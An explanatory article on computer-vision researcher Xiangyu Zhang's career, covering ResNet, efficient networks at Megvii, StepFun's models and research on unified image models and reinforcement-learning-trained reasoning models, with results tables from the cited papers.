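# Xiangyu Zhang's 2025 podcast interview with Zhang Xiaojun on their research career and on large models

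## What is the interview, and what career does it recount?

In 2025 Xiangyu Zhang gave the journalist Zhang Xiaojun a long interview in Chinese about their research career and large models, on the podcast 商业访谈录 (roughly, "Business Interviews"). Xiangyu Zhang is a Chinese computer-vision researcher and the chief scientist of StepFun, an AI company in Shanghai. They co-authored ResNet, a 2015 neural network whose central technique is now used in almost every large AI model.

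The host covers China's technology industry and founded the studio that produces the programme. According to Pod Engine's directory entry, *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, episodes run from two to seven hours, the first came out in April 2022, and there were 161 by October 2026. A researcher's memories at that length are best read alongside the papers, which give dates, affiliations and numbers.

There is little written record of the interview. lzwjava (2025), in *Xiangyu Zhang*, posted a page marked June 2025 that mentions a recent Mandarin-language podcast interview with Zhang, which suggests the interview dates from around then or slightly earlier. But a language model wrote the page from posts on X, without access to the recording, and most of it is guesswork about what someone with Zhang's background would probably discuss. The only theme it attributes to the interview itself is a gap between how well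 AI models understand images and how well they generate them, and the page is weak evidence for anything Zhang said. Firm evidence about Zhang's career comes from papers, a university profile and reporting on StepFun, and nothing below quotes or paraphrases the recording.

### Microsoft Research Asia and the problem of depth

According to Xi'an Jiaotong University's alumni profile, *【校友建功立业风采】张祥雨*, Zhang completed a doctorate there in 2017 under Jian Sun and Kaiming He, through a joint programme with Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. The headline credits Zhang with reading 1,800 papers in three years, or more than eleven a week.

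The group worked on image recognition, and its main test was ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that a program must sort into 1,000 categories. The best programs were convolutional networks, which are stacks of layers that each slide small filters over the output of the layer below. Through 2014 the winning networks kept getting deeper, but then adding layers stopped improving the results. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), He, Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Sun found a way to set a network's starting weights so that 30 layers could be trained, but their 30-layer network misclassified 38.56% of images, compared with 33.82% for a 14-layer one.

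In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the ResNet paper, the same four researchers ruled out the obvious explanation, overfitting. An overfitted network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, but their deeper networks had higher error than shallower ones even on the *training* images. If extra layers that only copy their input are put on top of a good shallow network, the resulting deeper network is exactly as good. A solution at least that good therefore existed, and the training procedure was failing to find it.

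Their remedy was the residual connection, a shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output, so that the layer learns only the difference. Suppose a few layers ought to compute some function H(x) of their input x. In a plain network they must learn H(x) outright. In a residual network they learn F(x) = H(x) − x, and the shortcut puts x back:

y = F(x) + x

If those layers work best by leaving their input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero. This is much easier than getting plain layers to reproduce their input exactly through several nonlinear steps.

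The cleanest test in the paper compares networks of 18 and 34 layers, with and without shortcuts. The shortcuts here add no parameters, so extra capacity can't explain the outcome. The figures are the share of ImageNet validation images for which the network's top prediction was wrong.

| Depth | Without shortcuts | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

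With 18 layers, the shortcut barely changes the final error. Going from 18 to 34 layers slightly raises the error without the shortcut, but lowers it by almost three points with it. The team then went up to 152 layers, and a combination of its networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%, meaning the right label was missing from the five best guesses for about one image in 28.

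Why it works was less settled than the numbers. A common explanation is that the training signal, the gradient, shrinks to nothing on its way back through many layers. The ResNet paper doubts this for its own plain networks, since they used a normalisation method that kept gradients at a healthy size, and it offers only a conjecture that deep plain networks learn impractically slowly. The follow-up by the same four, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), supplied some algebra. If nothing interferes with the shortcuts, the signal at a late layer L equals the signal at any earlier layer l plus a sum of everything the layers in between have added:

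x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + … + F(x_(L−1))

The derivative of this with respect to x_l is 1 plus a second term. Because of the 1, some of the training signal reaches the early layer unchanged, whatever the layers in between do. In a plain network, the corresponding derivative is a long product, which shrinks toward zero when many of its factors are small. The paper also reports that interfering with the signal's path, by halving both the shortcut and the learned part in a 110-layer network, raised the error on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark, from 6.61% to 12.35%.

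Residual connections made very deep networks trainable, but extra depth did not always improve results. The original paper includes a 1,202-layer network for CIFAR-10 that trained without difficulty but did worse on test images than the 110-layer version, with 7.93% error against 6.43%. The paper attributes this to overfitting on a small dataset. Zhang was still dealing with the limits of depth eleven years later.

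According to the alumni profile, Zhang was responsible for the underlying framework and the code, working with He, the first author. All four authors gave Microsoft Research as their affiliation. Some later accounts get this wrong. LabIndex's company profile *StepFun*, for example, states that Zhang co-authored ResNet "at Megvii Research". The mistake is easy to make because Sun and Zhang both moved to Megvii, a Beijing company best known for face recognition, and did their next work there.

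### Megvii: cheap networks, then wide ones

Megvii sold vision software, much of which had to run on phones. A 152-layer ResNet needs about 11 billion multiply-add operations per image. *ShuffleNet* (2017), by Zhang, Xinyu Zhou, Mengxiao Lin and Sun, presented a network designed to use between 10 and 150 million.

A layer's output consists of many channels, each a map of where some visual feature appears, and efficient networks use most of their computation to mix these channels. Splitting the channels into g groups and mixing only within each group divides that computation by g. But if every layer does this, the groups never exchange information, and the network becomes several thin, separate networks side by side. ShuffleNet therefore reorders the channels between layers, which requires no arithmetic. With six channels in three groups, (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), the shuffle yields 1, 3,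 5, 2, 4, 6, and the next layer's groups are (1, 3), (5, 2) and (4, 6), each of which draws on two of the old groups.

For a residual block with c input channels and m channels in its narrow middle, ResNet uses 2cm + 9m² operations at each position in the image, while ShuffleNet uses 2cm/g + 9m. The second term is smaller because ShuffleNet also filters each middle channel separately. With c = 240, m = 60 and g = 3, ResNet uses 61,200 operations and ShuffleNet 10,140, about a sixth as many. A designer can use the saved operations to add channels, which small networks badly need. At 40 million operations, ShuffleNet's ImageNet error was 7.8 percentage points lower than that of MobileNet, Google's network for the same purpose. According to the alumni profile, the design won Megvii vision orders from the phone makers OPPO and Xiaomi.

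On a phone chip, ShuffleNet ran about 13 times as fast as AlexNet, an older network of similar accuracy, although the operation count implied 18 times. The gap led the group to write a second paper. *ShuffleNet V2* (2018), by Ningning Ma, Zhang, Hai-Tao Zheng and Sun, argues that designers should measure speed on the device instead of counting operations, because moving data in and out of memory also takes time. It also warns against heavy use of grouped mixing, the first ShuffleNet's main technique.

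By the time of the alumni profile, Zhang, then 29, led a group of more than 30 people at Megvii and had moved on to AutoML, the automatic design of neural networks. The profile describes AutoML as exchanging computation for intelligence. *Single Path One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Uniform Sampling* (2019), by Zichao Guo, Zhang and colleagues, dates from this period. It trains one large network that contains every candidate design as a path through it. Each training step picks one path at random and updates only that path. An evolutionary search then tests paths using the weights they already have, which avoids training thousands of networks from scratch.

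"Computation for intelligence" could also describe scaling, which improves a model by adding parameters, data and computation. But AutoML uses computation to search for a better design, while scaling enlarges a design that is already good enough. Scaling won, at least in language, where the standard design became the transformer, a 2017 architecture in which every position in a text can draw directly on every other. Transformers use ResNet's residual connections around each of their layers.

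Around 2020, transformers began to beat convolutional networks on images too, and vision researchers had to ask why. The reason might be the attention mechanism itself, or only that attention covers the whole image at once, while convolutional networks had for years used filters three pixels wide. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022), by Xiaohan Ding, Zhang and colleagues, tested the second possibility with RepLKNet, a network whose filters are up to 31 pixels wide.

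The argument for larger filters again concerns depth. In principle, each added layer of small filters lets a wider area of the input affect an output. But the width of the area that has a real influence grows only in proportion to K√L, where K is the filter width and L the number of layers. Going from K = 3 to K = 31 widens that area about tenfold, while doing the same with depth alone would take about a hundred times as many layers. By this reckoning, very deep networks of small filters had been a poor way to draw on a wide area of the input, a striking conclusion for a co-author of ResNet.

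Wide filters add relatively little computation if each one handles a single channel. Enlarging the filters from 3 pixels to between 13 and 31 added 18.6% to the operations and 10.4% to the parameters. Large filters are harder to train, so the researchers ran a small filter alongside each large one during training and merged the two afterwards. The large filters also needed residual (shortcut) connections. In one of the paper's preliminary experiments, they improved a small network's accuracy by 0.77 points when it had these connections, but accuracy dropped to 53.98% without them.

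The largest RepLKNet classified 87.8% of ImageNet images correctly, matching strong vision transformers. That figure depended on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, which used 73 million images that Megvii had collected privately. The result is good evidence that a wide view accounts for much of the transformer's advantage in vision. It is weaker evidence on whether convolutional networks could keep pace as models and datasets grew, and researchers in the field mostly chose transformers anyway.

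### StepFun

Jiang Daxin, StepFun's chief executive, founded the company in April 2023. He was previously a senior Microsoft executive and chief scientist at Microsoft's Asian research laboratory. LabIndex lists Beijing as the place of founding, but The Wire China's *What is StepFun* (2025) and China AI Map's *StepFun (阶跃星辰)* describe a Shanghai company. The Wire China counts StepFun among China's "AI tigers", the press's name for a handful of well-funded start-ups that build their own large models. It also highlights StepFun's work on multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images.

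That emphasis was there from early on. KrASIA's *As AI consolidates, what makes StepFun worth a RMB 5 billion raise?* reports that the company planned to develop models for one kind of data first, then multimodal models, then models that both understand and generate within one system, and then models of the physical world. Jiang said the roadmap was not open to change. The company also meant to scale from the start. Jiang said it entered the market late because it had spent time building up the capacity for trillion-parameter models, and it hired Zhu Yibo, who had run large computing clusters at ByteDance, to build the systems.

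None of these profiles gives Zhang's own reasons for turning to large models or joining StepFun, but the move fits Zhang's earlier work. *DreamLLM* (2023), from a group that included Zhang and other Megvii researchers, had already tried to make one model both read and produce images, which is the third item on StepFun's list. Zhang was publishing with StepFun before Megvii co-founder Yin Qi became its chairman, so Yin's appointment does not explain the move. Yin took the chair in January 2026, when StepFun also closed a funding round of more than 5 billion yuan, according to DoNews' *阶跃星辰*.

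*NextStep-1*, a paper from the StepFun years by Han, Li and colleagues, including Jiang and Zhang, shows how far the work had moved. It describes a model that generates images by next-token prediction, which usually means predicting the next small piece of text from what came before. This model also predicts pieces of a picture, one after another, and a small add-on turns each prediction into image data. The team tried add-ons with 40 million, 157 million and 528 million parameters and got similar results. They concluded that the large transformer determines the picture and the add-on only decodes it.

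Depth became a focus again with Step 5, StepFun's flagship model for coding and other professional work, released on 1 December 2026 (IT之家, *阶跃星辰发布新一代旗舰模型 Step 5*, 2026). It has about 600 billion parameters, with about 27 billion active at a time, in a network that Zhang calls "narrow and deep". Zhang explained the choice in a conversation with students and staff at Tsinghua University, reported in the newspaper article *反思“窄而深”* (郑, 2026). Current models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and each step costs money. A deeper network might do more of the reasoning internally and write less.

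Step 5 uses 53% fewer output tokens per task than its preview version. Zhang declined to credit the architecture and said much of the gain came from good data in post-training, the stage after pre-training. In current models that stage usually includes reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones. Zhang saw no clear causal evidence that added depth had made the model use fewer tokens, and said that depth by itself had not solved multi-step reasoning. For a next model, they would consider running the same layers repeatedly in a loop, with training signals at intermediate points so that the network learns to use the extra passes. The 2015 ResNet paper could isolate the effect of shortcuts by comparing two 34-layer networks that were otherwise identical. Step 5 had no such comparison, so Zhang's caution about it seems right.

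Little press coverage of the 2025 podcast interview can be found. The StepFun story list on DoNews, a Chinese technology site, doesn't include the interview, but it has no stories at all from late December 2024 to late July 2025, so the omission is only weak evidence that DoNews didn't cover it.

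## Why does Zhang think one model struggles to both understand and generate images?

A unified model uses one network both to understand images, by producing text about them such as captions or answers to questions, and to generate images from text. Its builders hope that each skill will improve the other. For example, learning to draw a cat behind a dog ought to make the network better at identifying which animal is behind in a photograph. If the skills don't help each other, two specialist models would work as well.

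Written sources link this topic to Zhang's interview but don't report Zhang's reasoning there. Zhang's co-written papers and later remarks suggest that the difficulty arises because researchers lack a good representation of images, meaning an internal form that keeps what matters in a picture and is easy for a model to learn.

### Pictures and text as training material

Text is unusually good training material because people have already put meaning into it. To predict what follows "12 × 12 =", a model has to get the answer right. But a model that learns by filling in missing parts of a kitchen photograph can reduce its error a lot by getting the texture of the tiles right, and hardly at all by working out that the pan is hot. If this is correct, adding images without text should improve a model less than adding text does, and a unified model will depend on language for much of what it understands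 about a picture.

Researchers disagree about whether future models should centre on language or on the world. Zhang sat on a panel about this question in July 2026, which 智东西's *WAIC五位首席科学家交锋* (2026) reports. Qiu Xipeng of Fudan University argued that intelligence still depends on language, and that researchers should work on aligning other kinds of data with it. Zhao Deli, chief scientist of the DAMO Academy, disagreed, arguing that a language model compresses knowledge, a video generator compresses human behaviour, and a model can learn intelligence from either. Zhao's argument is more convincing for video than for still images, since predicting the next few seconds of a cooking video requires some understanding of what a hot pan does to an egg.

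Zhang's own view seems to lie between these. 郑 reports that in the Tsinghua conversation about Step 5, Zhang called computer code one way of representing the physical world but did not want to believe it was the final one. Zhang said the human brain clearly doesn't understand the world through code, and they believed, without offering evidence, that there must be a more fundamental representation that is also easier to learn.

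### DreamLLM

Representation was already the issue in 2023, when Zhang was one of two project leaders on a unified model at Megvii. *DreamLLM* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) criticizes earlier models that combined understanding and generation by having the language model summarize the intended picture for a separate generator to draw. The summary had to be in the format of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. But CLIP mostly learns what a picture and its caption have in common, and often misses what only the picture contains. The paper argues that forcing a language model to produce such summaries may cause more conflict than benefit.

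DreamLLM takes in web documents, with text and images in their original order. A CLIP encoder turns each image into a series of vectors, and a linear layer converts these into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, then produces text by next-token prediction. Its vocabulary has one extra token that marks where an image belongs.

When the model outputs the marker, 64 "dream queries" follow. These are vectors learned in training, and they pick up information from everything earlier in the document as they pass through the language model. A second linear layer passes the result to Stable Diffusion, an existing image generator, in place of its usual encoded prompt. The finished picture then goes back into the language model as input, so later sentences can refer to it.

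Stable Diffusion draws by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To teach the language model to steer this process, the team took real pictures, added noise to them, and had Stable Diffusion estimate the noise using the queries' output as a guide. The training error is

L = E ‖ε̂(z_t; C, t) − ε‖²

Here z_t is the noisy picture at noise level t, C is the guide, ε is the noise the team added, and ε̂ is Stable Diffusion's estimate of it. E denotes the average over pictures, noise levels and noise. Stable Diffusion's weights stay fixed, so training can lower the error only by producing a better C. The correction therefore passes back through Stable Diffusion into the queries and the language model, and C never has to match a CLIP summary.

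Training had three stages. The first trained only the linear layers and the queries, on about 30 million image-caption pairs. The second also trained the language model, on about 2 million web documents and 2 million captioned images. The third taught the model to follow instructions, using about 120,000 examples.

To see whether understanding and generating images helped each other, the team trained versions of the model on identical data with one objective or both. MM-Vet and VQAv2 test how well a model answers questions about images, and higher scores are better. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

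| Training objective | MM-Vet | VQAv2 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | – | – | 8.57 |
| Understanding only | 34.4 | 54.3 | – |
| Both | 35.9 | 56.6 | 8.46 |

The paper calls this synergy. The word is fair for understanding, although the gains are small and the paper reports single scores with no spread between runs. In one example, given a photograph of a cat and a dog, the understanding-only version answered that the dog was larger, while the jointly trained version picked the cat.

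The case is much weaker for generation. Stable Diffusion alone had an FID of 12.43, so DreamLLM was a large improvement. But DreamLLM's FID had already fallen to 8.76 after the first stage, before the language model's weights had changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from attaching a language model that was already good with text, and training it to understand images added very little.

When the team tried restoring the requirement to match CLIP's summaries, training collapsed. This supports the paper's objection to the earlier designs, at least for this architecture. DreamLLM was only partly unified, because it still relied on CLIP for its input and a separate network generated the images. NextStep-1, the later StepFun model, moved most of that work into the main transformer.

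DreamLLM's scores were good for 2023 but are now of historical interest. At the July 2026 panel, the host, SenseTime's chief scientist Lin Dahua, described image understanding as standard in the most advanced models. The question of whether understanding and generating images help each other has stayed relevant longer. The 2023 paper predicted that each skill would ground the other, while according to the second-hand account of the 2025 interview, Zhang discussed a gap between them. DreamLLM's scores are compatible with both the predicted benefit and a gap.

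### Does learning to draw improve understanding?

Two studies from 2025 found that understanding and generation clearly help each other. *Pisces* compared a unified model with versions that lacked one of the skills, using a reduced training set of 15 million captioned images, and reports that each skill improved the other. *UnifiedVisual* kept the understanding data at 120,000 examples while increasing the generation data. Scores rose steadily on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture.

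In both experiments, however, more training on generation also meant training on more images. The Pisces version without generation training never used the Shutterstock images that the other version learned to generate. The extra images might have helped just as much if the model had learned to describe them instead.

Broader comparisons are less favourable. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) tested more than 30 models and compared unified models with the understanding-only models they were built on. The unified models were generally worse at understanding, though they did better on some kinds of task. Generation may not account for the whole decline, since developers often change other things when they extend a model. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) reviews controlled studies and finds that training in understanding helps generation, but further training in generation does not consistently help understanding. *Can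 Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) also cites evidence that transfer between the two skills is uneven and varies with the concept.

DreamLLM had shown roughly the opposite, with understanding gaining more than generation. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) may explain the difference. It found that which skill benefits from the other depends on which parts of the network they share. The team started from a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and had it take in and produce raw pixels, without CLIP or Stable Diffusion, so that knowledge from another vision model could not affect the comparison.

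They tried three designs. In the fully shared design, everything passes through the language model. In the second, text goes through the language model and all images go through a new branch that starts from random weights. In the third, images the model has to understand also go through the language model, and only images it is generating use the new branch. The branches can still exchange information through attention. In the table, "separate" means one model trained only on understanding and another trained only on generation. Higher scores are better.

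| Design | Training | Reading text and charts | Visual and spatial detail | Following the prompt (GenEval2) | Image quality (HPSv3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | Separate | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 | 7.05 |
| Fully shared | Joint | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 | 5.92 |
| Branch for all images | Separate | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 | 7.72 |
| Branch for all images | Joint | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 | 7.97 |
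| Branch for drawing only | Joint | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 | 7.90 |

Jointly training the fully shared network helped understanding a little but made the pictures worse. DreamLLM, which also used one language model for both skills, had likewise gained mainly in understanding. Adding a branch for all images improved the pictures but reduced understanding. Wu and colleagues conclude that when both skills must use the same path, one dominates and the other mostly constrains it.

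The two skills still helped each other inside the network. When the researchers froze the fully shared model and tested its internal image features on classifying pictures, outlining objects and estimating depth, those from joint training did better. In the design with a branch for all images, joint training brought the features of generated pictures closer to those of their captions.

Giving only image generation its own branch avoided the trade-off. Images for understanding then take the same route as in the fully shared design, so the natural baseline for understanding is that design trained on understanding alone. The two understanding scores are 0.1 and 1.7 points higher than that baseline. For generation, the closest baseline is the generation-only model with its own image branch, and the GenEval2 score is 6.4 points higher. Generation therefore gained far more than understanding, in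 line with the asymmetry in *UMM-JEPA*. Some of the gain may come from extra training in reconstructing partly masked images, which only this design received.

The same table bears on the argument about text as training material. Among the models trained only to understand, moving images out of the language model and into the fresh branch lowered the text-and-chart score from 71.96 to 66.84. Weights that had already learned language evidently helped a great deal in understanding images. But the experiment used only one size of model, so it can't show how learning from images alone improves with scale. Wu and colleagues also cite recent work in which training to generate images and video produced strong general-purpose visual features, which counts against a sweeping claim that images teach a model little.

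The best evidence that drawing can teach understanding comes from their work on geometry, because it controls for the extra pictures a model sees when it learns to draw. One version of the model trained on geometry and other mathematics problems. Another also learned to draw and edit geometric diagrams. A third received the same diagrams but learned to describe them in words. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, the problems-only version scored 59.90, the version that described diagrams 63.56 and the version that drew them 65.39. On MathVerse, which covers mathematics with figures more generally, the scores were 60.13, 59.11 and 63.15, in the same order. Drawing beat describing on three of the four benchmarks and was half a point behind on the other.

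Joint training also helped with vector graphics, which are pictures written as drawing commands. The score for turning a picture into commands rose from 80.64 to 81.70, and the score for turning commands into a picture rose from 80.21 to 86.52. On tasks about three-dimensional space, average understanding rose from 57.15 to 59.01, and the model became better at drawing a missing view. In all these cases, reading a picture and drawing one use much the same knowledge. With general training data, the benefit to understanding was small, and it disappeared when the architecture was wrong. It is reasonable to doubt unified models given what usually happens, but the obstacle doesn't look fundamental.

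Emu3, a unified model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, uses next-token prediction both to understand and to generate images. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* describes a study in *Nature* in which Emu3 performed about as well as leading specialised models at each. That is good evidence that one network can hold both skills without losing much, but it doesn't show that either skill improved the other, because two skills that merely coexisted would produce the same result.

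### Drawing in a single pass

Some of the difficulty may come from how models draw, as well as from how they learn. Someone asked to draw a clock as it will look in 50 minutes would work out the time, draw the hands, and perhaps check them. A generator that goes straight from the request to the picture has no separate stage for working out the time or checking the hands. Diffusion models take many steps, but these steps turn noise into a picture without producing any written reasoning about the request.

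*Understanding vs. Generation* proposes a remedy along these lines. It reports that improving a model's generation often weakens its understanding, and vice versa, and suggests that the two compete within the network. Its method replaces single-step generation with a cycle in which the model generates a picture, examines it and generates again. The model therefore uses its understanding as it generates, and the paper reports that this eased the trade-off and produced better pictures.

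Current unified models can already mix reasoning and drawing to some extent. They can produce documents of text and pictures, revise their own images, and make edits that a user has described only indirectly. Wu and colleagues used these indirect requests to test whether a single model has any advantage over two specialists. Their unified model reasoned about the request, wrote an explicit instruction and then drew the result. In the two-model system, one model wrote the instruction and the other carried it out. All the models started from the same weights and learned from the same editing examples.

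The unified model scored higher than the two specialists on RISEBench, a benchmark of edits that require reasoning (18.88 against 16.66), and on the similar KRIS-Bench (68.33 against 66.48). Both systems wrote out an intermediate step, so that step can't explain the difference. The unified model may have benefited from keeping its reasoning available while it generated the image, whereas the second specialist received the original picture, the request and the explicit instruction, but not the reasoning behind that instruction. The two specialists did better on RISEBench's logic problems, though, scoring 11.76 against 9.41.

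## What does Zhang say reasoning models fix, and what do they expect next?

A reasoning model is trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering, as OpenAI's o1 was in 2024. Zhang's clearest written contribution on the subject is *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), by Jingcheng Hu, Zhang and colleagues. It found that rewarding a pre-trained model only for correct answers is enough to make it reason at length. By December 2026, in the Tsinghua conversation, Zhang was more concerned with the resources that written reasoning uses and with how a network might do more of its reasoning internally.

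### Why imitating text can teach a model to skip steps

People who write mathematics leave out steps their readers can fill in. A textbook may go straight from 17 × 24 to 408, and next-token prediction trains a model to do the same. But a model does a limited amount of computation per token, so if it goes straight to the answer, it has to do most of the work before writing the first digit. Writing 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 first spreads the work over many tokens and lets the model reread its partial results.

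As an invented example, suppose a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, it gets the whole solution right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If it skips steps by merging them into five double steps, and gets each right 95% of the time, its success rate falls to about 77% (0.95⁵). Skipping raises the success rate only if the model gets each double step right more than about 98% of the time (0.99²).

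In published results, larger models mostly do better at mathematics, although one might expect them to skip more steps because they imitate human writing better. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues gave Google's PaLM models a few solved examples, with either bare answers or full working, and then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

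| PaLM parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Larger models did better in both columns. The largest was also far more capable than its direct answers showed, which fits the idea that pre-training makes models tend to answer too soon.

Adding steps helps only up to a point, though. *When More Is Less* (2025), by Yuyang Wu and colleagues, found that accuracy rises and then falls as a chain of thought gets longer. The best length was longer for harder problems and shorter for more capable models. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* (2024), Tengxiao Liu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of full and shortened solutions, and the models learned to use fewer steps without losing accuracy. The problem arises when a model takes bigger steps than it can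 manage reliably, and there is little sign that model size alone makes this worse.

### Rewarding the answer

Finished solutions also leave out the false starts. Violet Xiang, Charlie Snell and colleagues, in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), use the term "meta chain-of-thought" for the reasoning needed to arrive at a particular chain of thought. A published proof is a chain of thought. The abandoned attempts, checks and changes of plan that led to it belong to the meta chain-of-thought. If q is a question, z the exploration, s the written solution and a the answer, then

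p(a, s | q) = Σ_z p(z | q) · p(a, s | z, q)

The sum runs over all the explorations z that could have led to the solution. Ordinary training text contains q, s and a, but hardly ever z. This matters little for an easy problem, because the exploration is short. For a hard problem, such as a proof that took its author a week, z may be many times longer than s. A model that has only seen s then has to guess its way to the solution.

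Reinforcement learning can work without the missing record. The model writes its own exploration, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to backtrack, because training reinforces habits such as checking a result or trying another method if they lead to more correct answers.

OpenAI described o1 as the product of large-scale reinforcement learning but published few details. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its own method much more fully in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's R1-Zero model went directly from pre-training to reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning in the required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to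 re-examine earlier steps.

### Open-Reasoner-Zero

Hu, Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how simple this training could be. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters that had only been pre-trained. DeepSeek had used the same model for a smaller version of its R1-Zero experiment, so the two runs are comparable. The StepFun team's reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no credit for format or good intermediate steps.

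Their algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method from 2017 that limits how far each update can move the model. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how likely an unfinished answer is to succeed. With the settings the team chose, the training signal for a token at point t is simply

A_t = R − V(s_t)

where R is the final reward and V(s_t) is the critic's estimate from the text so far. If the critic gives an answer a 30% chance and it turns out right, the signal is +0.7, and training makes the token more likely. If the answer turns out wrong, the signal is −0.3. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average.

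The team also dropped a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and training remained stable. The paper attributes this partly to the critic, which learned to assign low values to repetitive text, a common failure in such training.

The table compares the result with DeepSeek's run and with a third model, which DeepSeek trained from the same Qwen model to imitate solutions from its much larger R1. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

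| Model, all from Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48.1 | 92.2 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek, imitation of R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero claims better scores than DeepSeek's run, but a lead of 1.1 points on a 30-problem competition is effectively a tie. The real achievement was matching DeepSeek with a simpler, fully published recipe. The team also reports needing only a tenth as many training steps, which doesn't necessarily mean a tenth of the compute, because the amount of work in a step can vary. Open-Reasoner-Zero generated 64 answers to each of 128 problems at every step, or 8,192 answers.

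The bottom row shows that the same starting model gained far more from copying a stronger reasoner than from its own trial and error through reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers may be enough to start a model reasoning, but how far it gets seems to depend a lot on what it already knows.

### New abilities or better odds?

Some researchers go further and argue that this training mostly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do. Yang Yue and colleagues made the case in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

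1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem only 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise that 2% to 60%, which would greatly improve the single-attempt score without letting the model solve any problem it couldn't already solve with enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several models and kinds of task. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them. Training had apparently narrowed the range of approaches the models tried. A model can reach a correct number through bad reasoning, especially over hundreds of attempts, so the team also read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning in some of the original models' answers.

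Two further results suggest that the starting model matters a great deal. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size the same reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. Qwen improved much more. It already checked its work and backtracked before the training, while Llama rarely did either. After the researchers showed Llama examples of both behaviors, it improved about as much as Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

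*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, poses a harder problem for anyone working with Qwen. Correct rewards raised one Qwen mathematics model's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The random rewards carried no information about which answers were right, so most of that gain must have come from bringing out behaviour the model already had. Other model families showed no such effect. Open-Reasoner-Zero used a different Qwen model, and its scores alone can't show whether training added new ability or brought out existing ability.

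The best counter-evidence comes from longer and more varied training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model consistently solved some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak, and small where it was already good. Yue and colleagues had mostly tested mathematics and code, which Qwen's pre-training covers heavily.

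Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue tested this more directly in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could do, even when they had 128 attempts, but only on problems slightly beyond their reach. It also helped them apply a skill in a new setting only if pre-training had included at least a little of that setting. This would explain both camps' results, because training on problems a model can already solve makes it more consistent, while training on somewhat harder ones can teach it something new.

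### Reasoning about pictures

Zhang's group next tried to carry these habits over to images. *Open Vision Reasoner* (2025), by Yana Wei, Liang Zhao and colleagues, including Zhang, started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could read text and images. The team first trained it on a large collection of written reasoning without pictures, then used nearly 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning that included pictures. The model began to re-examine images during the text-only stage, before it had been shown any examples of this. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the habits that helped.

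This gives some support to the view, discussed earlier, that language supplies much of what a model understands about a picture. The finished model scored 95.3% on MATH500, which is all text, and 51.8% on MathVision, which sets competition problems with figures. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure how much adding pictures lowers the score, but the model had much more room to improve on the visual problems.

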